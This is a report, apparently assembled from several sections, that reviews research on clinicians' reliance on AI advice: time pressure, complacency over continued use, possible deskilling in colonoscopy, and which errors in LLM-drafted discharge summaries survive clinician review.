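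A related luggage experiment found no effect of time pressure on reliance. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds per bag. Accuracy was 84% with the shorter limit and 90% with the longer one, and the aid didn't change that gap. The researchers offer three reasons why their result differs from Rice's. Their time limits were milder, their aid was right only 85% of the time, and the task was easy enough that people did slightly better without the aid (88% compared with 86%), so it was sensible to ignore it.

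These differences fit the cost-benefit account. Under a severe limit, people have no time to look for themselves, so they can only follow the aid or guess. With a milder limit, they still have time to look, and good reason to do so if the aid is mediocre.

The effect of time pressure also depends on how much effort it takes to consult the aid. In the luggage experiment, the advice was a red or green circle, which can be read at a glance, but a written rationale takes time to read. Suppose a physician has two minutes and needs 90 seconds to look through the test results and 50 seconds to read a 200-word rationale. She can't do both. Time pressure makes her more dependent on the AI if she reads the rationale and skips the results, and less dependent if she does the reverse. She might also accept the AI's diagnosis without reading its reasoning. She would then rely more on its answer but use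 its explanation less, and a study that recorded only her final decision would not show this difference.

Counting how often people change their answers can be a misleading way to measure their reliance on automation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials with the two-second limit and 14.8% with the ten-second limit. But people who had seen the faces for only two seconds made more mistakes in their first answers, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch.

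When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with the two-second limit and by 31% with the ten-second limit. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two system errors per limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's verdict, whereas clinicians can usually go back to the evidence. Time pressure may matter most by discouraging them from doing so.

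### Advice that is hard to verify

Human-factors researchers have mostly studied automation bias in people doing several tasks at once. David Lyell, Enrico Coiera and colleagues pointed out that it also occurs in people who have only one task. They argue, in Rosbach and colleagues' summary, that the difficulty of verifying the automated output may itself contribute to the bias. If so, letting a clinician work on one case without interruption won't solve the problem when the advice takes a long time to verify.

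*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by Lyell, Coiera and colleagues, reports an experiment with prescribing software. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software failed to flag, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected these errors. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

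The result for complex tasks does not necessarily count against the argument about verification, because a complex case can still contain advice that is easy to verify. Prescribing for a patient who takes fifteen drugs is complicated, yet a clinician may be able to check a particular alert with one look at a reference book. A simple case can also come with advice that is hard to verify, such as the claim that stenosis, not an arrhythmia, made the patient faint. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to hold the case constant and vary only the effort needed to verify the advice, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes.

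Time pressure probably does the most harm where verification requires a complete search. A luggage screener can stop as soon as she sees a knife, but she has to inspect the whole bag to be sure that it is safe. In the 2021 luggage experiment, participants with the shorter limit cut their search short mainly in bags without a weapon. Their miss rate was about 9 percentage points higher, while their false alarm rate was only 4 points higher. Part of the difference in misses is artificial, because the experiment counted running out of time as "no weapon". Still, a physician checking whether the LLM left out any facts also has to complete the search to be sure that it didn't.

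### Deadlines, workload, interruptions and fatigue

"Time pressure" is a loose term for several conditions that clinicians often face together. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists at work seldom have a countdown for each image. They have a pile of samples to finish and can decide which ones to hurry. A physician with a heavy caseload can likewise spend ten minutes on one rationale and ten seconds on the next, so she has to pick the right one to read carefully. An experiment with the same time limit for every case can't measure how well she chooses.

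Workload also includes doing several things at once. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, lists three conditions in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors: the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at the same time, and they are at the end of a shift. Most of the studies Goddard reviewed support the point about workload. Interruptions, however, made no difference in the prescribing experiment. Fatigue might reduce checking at the end of a night shift even when a clinician has plenty of time.

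Some of these conditions may increase reliance by lowering confidence. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants looked up answers to clinical questions under varying time pressure. Those under low pressure were 46% more confident in their answers than those under high pressure, and their stress was 42% lower. In the face-matching experiment, participants who had first guessed switched to the system's wrong verdict 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been certain. A hurried clinician may therefore defer to the AI because she doubts herself, even if she would have had time to check. No single experiment here measured the whole sequence from time pressure to lower confidence to deference, and people are also less confident about hard cases, which they tend to get wrong anyway.

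### LLM rationales under time pressure

Participants in these experiments saw percentages, alerts, coloured circles or one-word verdicts, so none of the experiments tested clinicians reading an LLM's rationale under a time limit. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but the studies in that review didn't test this directly. The common claim that busy clinicians will accept long AI explanations without checking them combines the effects of time pressure and long text, but the evidence for each comes from separate experiments.

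The reading times strongly support part of the claim, since a physician with two minutes can't read 1,500 words properly, let alone check them. Suppose a rationale makes 30 claims, each with the earlier 2% chance of being wrong, and she catches 60% of the errors in the claims she checks. If she has time to check only ten, the formula for surviving errors gives a 38% chance that at least one error gets past her, compared with 21% if she checks them all.

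How a hurried physician treats the text she leaves unread is less certain. She might take its length as a sign of careful work and accept the diagnosis. But the details of a rationale can't persuade her if she doesn't read them. In Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment, highly rated explanations misled people. A hurried reader who skipped such an explanation might agree with the wrong finding less often than a colleague who read every word.

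Researchers could test how time pressure affects checking by giving clinicians the same cases with the same planted errors, and varying the length of the rationale and the time available. They would need to track which parts of the rationale and the patient record each clinician opened, and her final decision. If time pressure mainly makes clinicians skip the rationale, a shorter one might help. If they read it but don't open the record, links from each claim to its source would probably help more. The answer also matters for regulation, because US rules on clinical software treat time-critical decisions as a special case.

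## How does reliance on AI change with continued use?

A physician who has just started using an LLM has good reason to read its rationales closely. If she checks them against ultrasound reports ten times and they agree every time, the eleventh check will seem less worthwhile. After a few months she may skim the page and look up only what surprises her. Human-factors researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system too little because it has usually been right.

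### How checking falls away

This can happen to a sensible person. By the earlier rule, checking is worth her time if it takes less than the AI's error rate × her chance of catching an error × the loss from missing one. She doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it from experience. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical formula, puts the chance that the next output is wrong at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n outputs without an error. The table combines this estimate with the earlier figures of a 60% chance of catching an error and a loss of 60 minutes per missed error.

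| Outputs in a row with no error noticed | Estimated error rate | Worthwhile checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 2% | 42 seconds |
| 200 | 0.5% | 11 seconds |

It is reasonable for a clinician to check an LLM somewhat less after a long run without errors, but she can count only the errors she notices. Suppose the LLM is wrong in 2% of cases and she catches 60% of its errors. She has a 55% chance of getting through 50 cases without noticing an error. If she then checks less carefully and catches only 20%, she has a 45% chance of getting through the next 200 cases without noticing one, although the LLM will be wrong in about four of them. Each error she misses looks to her like a correct output, which gives her another reason to check less.

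### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People often miss things that seldom appear, which is a well-established pattern called the prevalence effect. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested whether people also miss an AI's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. In one experiment, 208 online workers looked for a T among similar L shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around each T it found. The AI was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group.

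Workers with the most accurate AI did best overall (97% correct, compared with 87% for those with the least accurate). But they were worse at catching one simple error, a box drawn around an L, which they could see just by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone did so when the AI was often wrong, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95% of the time. When the AI overlooked a T, workers found it less than 70% of the time, however accurate the AI was. People working without AI found 74% of the Ts.

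The evidence that more accurate AI makes people complacent is limited. Each worker with the 95% accurate AI saw it wrongly box an L only twice. Three further experiments, with AIs that were 70% to 90% accurate, gave mixed results, and in two of them workers caught this error more often when the AI was more accurate. The workers were also laypeople looking at letters, with nothing at stake.

Matzen and colleagues also asked workers how accurate they thought the AI had been. Among those whose AI was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% for people who judged its accuracy correctly. Their trust may have made them search less, but the overestimate could equally be a result of poor checking, since people who overlook errors can't know how many there were.

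Rare errors are harder to catch, even for someone who never stops paying attention. Suppose a physician notices something odd in 80% of wrong rationales and 10% of right ones. If the LLM errs in 10% of cases, nearly half of her doubts (47%) are justified. If it errs in 1% of cases, only about 7% are, and she follows up about a dozen false leads for every real error she finds. Her judgement is as good as before, but she learns to ignore her doubts because so few of them are justified.

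Patients can still be safer with a more accurate LLM, even if physicians catch a smaller share of its errors. In 1,000 cases, an LLM that errs 10% of the time makes 100 mistakes, and a physician who catches 60% of them misses 40. An LLM that errs 1% of the time makes ten, and if she catches only 20% of those, she misses eight. But her review now removes two errors instead of 60, so a hospital that relies on it as a separate safeguard gets very little protection from it. A small improvement in the LLM could even do harm. If its error rate drops from 5% to 4% while her catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, the number of errors she misses per 1,000 cases rises from 20 to 24.

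### An AI that gets worse

A system with a good record can also become less accurate after a software fault or a change in the patient population. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced physicians.

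Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw a graph of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

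Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves, and the researchers expected it to help people resist the AI's errors.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% for the first ten sounds to 58% for the last ten. Even in the first ten, participants did worse than the AI alone, so they must have overruled some correct advice. From the second ten onwards, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people, as measured by the first answers of the group that classified before seeing the advice. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate during the session, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the fall.

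Recording a judgement first didn't help. For the last ten sounds, people who had done so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. It would be rash to conclude that cognitive forcing made things worse. The two groups' accuracy did change differently over the session to a statistically significant degree, but scores varied so much between individuals that the final gap, taken alone, could be chance. (Other tests of this remedy come up later in the report.)

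Only six participants (12.5%), three in each group, said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline.

Schlicker and colleagues suspect that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their unaided first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. The researchers describe this as exploratory.

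A calculation shows why physicians would naturally doubt themselves. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, the two disagree on 30% of the sounds. When the AI is always wrong, they disagree on 75%. She can see that disagreements are becoming more common, but not whether she or the AI is wrong. Because she has been told that the AI is 96% accurate, she could reasonably conclude that the sounds are getting harder.

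The experiment was artificial. The AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 sounds, always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. It is unclear how much of the final result came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched graphs. Participants knew little about the patients, and nearly half had no professional experience. They had also seen the AI do well on only ten sounds. A doctor who has relied on a system for a year might trust it more than they did, or might know its usual output well enough to notice a change sooner.

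### Why patient outcomes may not correct the doctor

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors lose faith in a bad AI once they see what happens to their patients. Each physician imagined 60 patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a drug still in development, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

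In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of those it labelled less sensitive. At that rate, about seven fewer patients out of 30 in the second group would recover than if all were treated. When physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, their average was 70 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the less sensitive group, though the correct rating was 50 for both. The AI's label therefore made them overrate the drug for the highly sensitive group.

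In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians' average ratings were 68 and 47.

The physicians had all the information they needed, but the AI's labels had influenced whom they treated and therefore what they saw. The table shows the estimated experience of an average physician in the second experiment.

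| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 23 | 11 |
| Recovered after treatment | 16 | 8 |
| Not treated | 7 | 19 |
| Recovered without treatment | 5 | 13 |

A physician had to compare recovery rates in treated and untreated patients to find out that the drug was useless. If she just remembered how often patients got better after she treated them, she had seen 16 recoveries among the highly sensitive patients and eight among the rest, as the AI would have led her to expect. She also had only about seven untreated patients in the highly sensitive group for comparison. Psychologists call the mistaken belief that a useless drug works a causal illusion. It is most likely when both treatment and recovery are common.

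Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it higher, as this explanation predicts, though they may have given it more often because they already believed in it. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were not influenced more by its labels than other physicians were when choosing whom to treat.

Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that saw labels from a human expert, and none that saw no labels. Their earlier study of the general public found the same pattern without attributing the classification to an AI, so the problem may be with labels in general. The physicians also knew nothing about the patients except the label, so ignoring it would have been odd, at least at first.

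Feedback in a real clinic is usually worse than in these experiments. If the physician refers the woman with moderate stenosis for a valve replacement and she feels better afterwards, the LLM's advice will look sound. The physician won't find out how the woman would have done without surgery, and may not hear about the outcome for months, if at all.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Each of these experiments measured behaviour over a few dozen cases or a single sitting. The best-known evidence from months of practice comes from colonoscopy, but it addresses a different question, how well doctors work when the AI is off. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

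*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

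Other things changed at the same time, so the fall in adenoma detection isn't proof that AI erodes doctors' skills, although many people took it as proof. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, but they had no record of how long endoscopists spent looking.

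The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for it. Fewer adenomas among the patients, or more hurried examinations, would explain lower rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, from the same figures, that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

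The fall in detection rates was also uneven. Five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while 14 male endoscopists went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two thirds of the drop in detections. Rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, as they would if those initial rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination didn't change.

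Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general trend over time on the grounds that such experienced doctors' abilities would hardly change in a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that AI reduced those abilities. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they had AI. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a marker on the screen may still know what an adenoma looks like.

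In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. That could be beneficial overall while the AI is on, but it would do little to reassure patients examined without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. Sánchez likewise treats the result as an early signal.

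### Newer evidence on loss of skill

Two other studies found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

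| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a modest decline.

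Timing may also matter, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. The AI had not measurably helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced ones had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase.

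The longest study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at one hospital in Japan that had AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the rest stayed about the same. Three years of practice alone might explain that improvement. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

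These were mostly doctors who had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who train with it from the start might never acquire the skill that experienced doctors are thought to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report the opposite. Trainees who started with AI later did better independent colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. A 2026 review of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, names the effect on later unaided performance as the priority for future research.

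None of the colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors became more likely to accept the AI's mistakes over time. An endoscopist could stay skilled at finding adenomas but stop questioning the AI's markers, or lose that skill and keep questioning them. The claim that clinicians check less with continued use is an inference from short experiments and from the reasoning about clean records. No study here has followed clinicians reading LLM rationales for months.

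The closest evidence comes from a survey about problem-solving in general. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who used AI daily rose from 76% to 96% over three rounds, while confidence in checking its answers to complex problems fell from 65% to 59%. The paper presents this as a warning that people come to depend on AI faster than they learn to check it. But lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean worse checking, because people who have been misled by a plausible wrong answer have good reason to feel less sure of their ability to check.

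## Which errors survive review in AI-drafted clinical documents?

Clinicians who use LLMs at work use them most often for paperwork. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to easy access, since anyone can ask a browser-based chatbot for a referral letter without the hospital approving it or connecting it to other systems. Another reason is the amount of paperwork, since doctors in outpatient clinics spend nearly half their working day on records and desk work. The paper cites a 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners in which one in four used generative AI, mostly for documentation, and 95% of those users had no professional training in it.

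The documents are mainly notes of individual visits, replies to patients' online messages, and discharge summaries, which tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital. The LLM writes a draft, and a clinician edits it and signs or sends it. Discharge summaries are especially hard to write by hand. Goldsmith (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, points out that one clinician often has to compile the summary although a whole team treated the patient. The clinician has to gather facts from admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results, and about 80% of the record is free text.

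### How checking a draft differs from checking a diagnosis

A draft mostly states what happened, and in that respect it should be easier to check than a diagnosis. If the woman with aortic stenosis spends four days in hospital, her discharge summary will list her valve area, her new drugs and the date of her next appointment. The physician can check each of these against the record without having to think of a rival explanation.

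An AI-drafted clinical document contains dozens of small statements rather than a single conclusion to accept or reject, and a wrong dose in the middle doesn't make the rest look suspicious. The physician also edits the wording as she reads, which may distract her from checking the facts. An emergency doctor who examined the patient an hour ago can check much of the draft from memory, but a junior doctor who joined the ward on the patient's last day can't.

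A wrong diagnosis does harm if the physician acts on it, whereas an error in a signed record can do harm months later, when another doctor relies on it. That doctor will probably take the error as established fact because a colleague signed the record.

### What doctors caught in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the most direct evidence on which errors survive, a trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to one of two methods. Doctors either assembled the discharge documents from standard templates or edited drafts by an LLM that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of these drafts before signing them.

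| Type of error | In the AI drafts | Removed by clinicians | Left in the signed records | Left per 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that nothing in the record supported | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 | 7 |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 | 28 |

The gap between the two removal rates is probably not due to chance. The 95% intervals run from about 61% to 93% for the additions and from 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. The intervals are calculated as if every error were independent, but an LLM may expand the same abbreviation wrongly in one draft after another. That would make the uncertainty larger than the intervals suggest, as would having a few doctors review most of the drafts.

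According to Yesil, doctors easily spot claims without support in the chart but skim past plausible expansions of medical shorthand. An unsupported claim stands out because the doctor doesn't remember doing or writing what it describes, whereas a wrong expansion replaces something she did write. For example, "NAD" means "no abnormality detected" to some doctors and "no acute distress" to others. If the LLM picks the wrong one, the sentence still reads naturally and sounds reassuring, and the doctor may remember writing "NAD".

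The difference may also be partly due to how people edit. An unsupported addition is often a spare sentence, and a doctor may delete it because the document is too long, without noticing that it is false. A wrong expansion tends to be part of a sentence that the document needs, so trimming won't remove it. The 82% is therefore an upper limit on the share of additions that doctors recognised as errors. Neither figure covers facts that the LLM left out.

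The surviving errors seem to have been minor. None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. Only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, however, so the true rate of serious discrepancies with AI could still be as high as about 5%, or 500 records a year in a department that discharges 10,000 children. Families understood their discharge information about equally well with either method. The trial took place in one hospital, and the analysis left out nearly a quarter of the randomised children.

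### Editing and detecting

Clinicians changed 83% of the paediatric drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors in the table survived. A hospital that looked only at its edit log could therefore overestimate how well review catches errors, because an edit may only change punctuation.

Suppose two doctors each review 100 drafts, 40 of which contain one factual error. The first doctor changes 80 drafts, mostly to improve the wording, and removes 10 errors. The second changes 35 drafts and removes 30 errors. The edit count makes the first doctor look more careful, although she signs 30 records that still contain an error and her colleague signs 10.

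A low edit count is just as ambiguous. BestBETs' *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine* describes a simulation in which 16 participants each handled three scripted emergency visits and left 69% of the sections in the AI's notes unedited. Those sections may have been correct, or the participants may have missed errors in them.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests that people overlook errors in drafts they leave alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital tested an AI tool on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the AI's summaries less than they edited physicians' summaries. But the senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. They also rated the AI drafts as more complete and similarly concise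 and cohesive.

William Small, who led the study, attributes the extra errors to automation bias, saying that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. That is plausible, but the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. If a physician's draft has two errors and an AI draft has four, residents who catch half the errors in each will leave twice as many in the AI summary, even though they were equally careful with both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to count the errors before and after the residents' edits. The hospital has since linked every fact in the AI's summaries to its source note, which makes each fact quicker to check.

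Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients have the same weakness. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 such studies, published between 2023 and 2025. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. These studies commonly measure edit distance, which is how much the draft must change to become the message the clinician sent. Because the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, a doctor can increase the edit distance by cutting two friendly sentences while leaving a wrong dose uncorrected.

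Time savings in these studies were inconsistent. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting the AI's mistakes can take up doctors' time. A physician who knows the answer can often write a three-sentence reply faster than she can check a draft. Deleting the draft is then sensible, so low use of the drafts doesn't necessarily mean they were bad.

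### When editing improves a draft and when it doesn't

Two studies kept the unedited drafts and had specialists rate them alongside the edited versions. Their results point in opposite directions.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six Korean emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited an LLM's drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors in a Japanese eye department prepared discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, eight by editing AI drafts and nine by hand.

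| Rating | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, completeness (1 to 5) | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Korea, correctness (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Korea, conciseness (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Korea, clinical utility (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Japan, discharge summary (0 to 10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Japan, referral letter (0 to 10) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

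The Korean physicians made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. In cases that had involved another specialty, raters found the unedited draft more useful than the edited one. The losses were small, and raters agreed poorly about correctness. When Song and colleagues used only each rater's first look at each case, the losses were no longer significant. Still, the review can't have added much accuracy if the notes were no more correct afterwards.

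The starting quality of the drafts probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The Korean drafts scored higher than the physicians' own notes for completeness and correctness, and editing moved them partway back towards what the physicians would have written. The Japanese drafts, which came from a small, fast model filling in templates, scored below the doctors' own documents, so the doctors had much to correct.

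Time may also matter. The Korean physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each draft, compared with 69.5 seconds writing by hand. The Japanese doctors spent more than six minutes on a discharge summary, and their saving of about a minute was not statistically significant. They took longer on the AI-drafted referral letters, though that difference could also be due to chance. A single specialist rated each Japanese case, which makes those scores less reliable than the Korean ones.

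Song and colleagues also looked for specific errors in their 50 drafts, and found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Doctors in the paediatric study also removed most of the invented content. However, the Korean physicians had written up the same patient earlier that day, so they knew the case better than many reviewers would.

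For the six omissions, the researchers found that 21 of 36 (58%) of the physicians' handwritten versions had left out the same item. They concluded that the missing items were of low importance. That may be right, but a physician who wouldn't have thought to include a fact is also unlikely to notice its absence from a draft. The researchers did not report whether the physicians restored any of the missing items when they edited the drafts, which would have measured how well review catches omissions.

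### Ratings of unedited drafts

The favourable evidence on AI-drafted documents comes mostly from physicians' ratings of the drafts. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot on a Stanford hospital ward, where 11 physicians received a new AI summary of each patient's stay every night. The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a draft, check it against earlier notes and add citations. Physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges. They also rated the safety of 100 unedited summaries and judged that 88% had no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk.

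The physicians reported omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. The Stanford researchers say the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but this count, like the earlier ones, includes only omissions that physicians noticed.

Some of the missing content was diagnostic uncertainty. For example, the ward team might have written that the woman's breathlessness was "probably due to stenosis, anaemia not excluded", while the draft says only that it was due to stenosis. The draft would be nearly correct, but her own doctor would have no reason to order a blood count to check for anaemia.

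The 88% figure applies to the drafts before anyone corrected them. If the other 12% is typical, about 26 of the roughly 219 discharges in which physicians used the AI's text started from a draft with some potential for harm. The ratings don't show how many of the signed versions still had that potential.

According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors in the largest evaluation, in London, judged summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays without knowing which ones GPT-4o mini had written. They would have signed 92% of the AI's summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that 26.2% of the AI's versions scored 3 or higher for potential harm from wrong or missing information in the clinical summary, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'.

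This is good evidence that the AI's drafts were better than the summaries patients actually took home. But approval did not guarantee a low harm score. The doctors declined to approve only 8% of the AI's summaries, while 26.2% had a harm score of 3 or more. Even if every rejected summary was in that higher-harm group, at least 18% of the AI's summaries were approved despite scoring 3 or more. The "minor changes" might have fixed some of these problems, but nobody made them because the doctors were rating old cases.

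Approval rates also depend on how researchers ask the question. In Goldsmith's earlier development study at Imperial, doctors first answered yes or no to whether they would sign a summary, and 53% of the answers were yes. The team then revised the LLM's instructions and added the option "yes, with minor changes". Approval rose to 82%, but the share of plain yes answers barely changed, at 54%. The new instructions may have improved some bad drafts enough that they needed only minor changes, or the new option may have let hesitant doctors approve drafts of the same quality. In the final test on nine cases, doctors were willing to sign eight summaries but rated only seven clinical summaries as accurate, so they were willing to sign at least one that they had not rated as accurate.

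AI compared less favorably with physicians in an evaluation at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians compared unedited AI summaries of 100 hospital stays with the physician-written originals. They rated the two about equal in overall quality and found the AI's more coherent. But the AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the physicians', and their potential for harm was higher, though low in both (0.84 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7). The models, instructions and hospitals differed from those in London, as did the quality of the human summaries, so whether AI drafts are safer than doctors' own depends a good deal on which doctors they are compared with.

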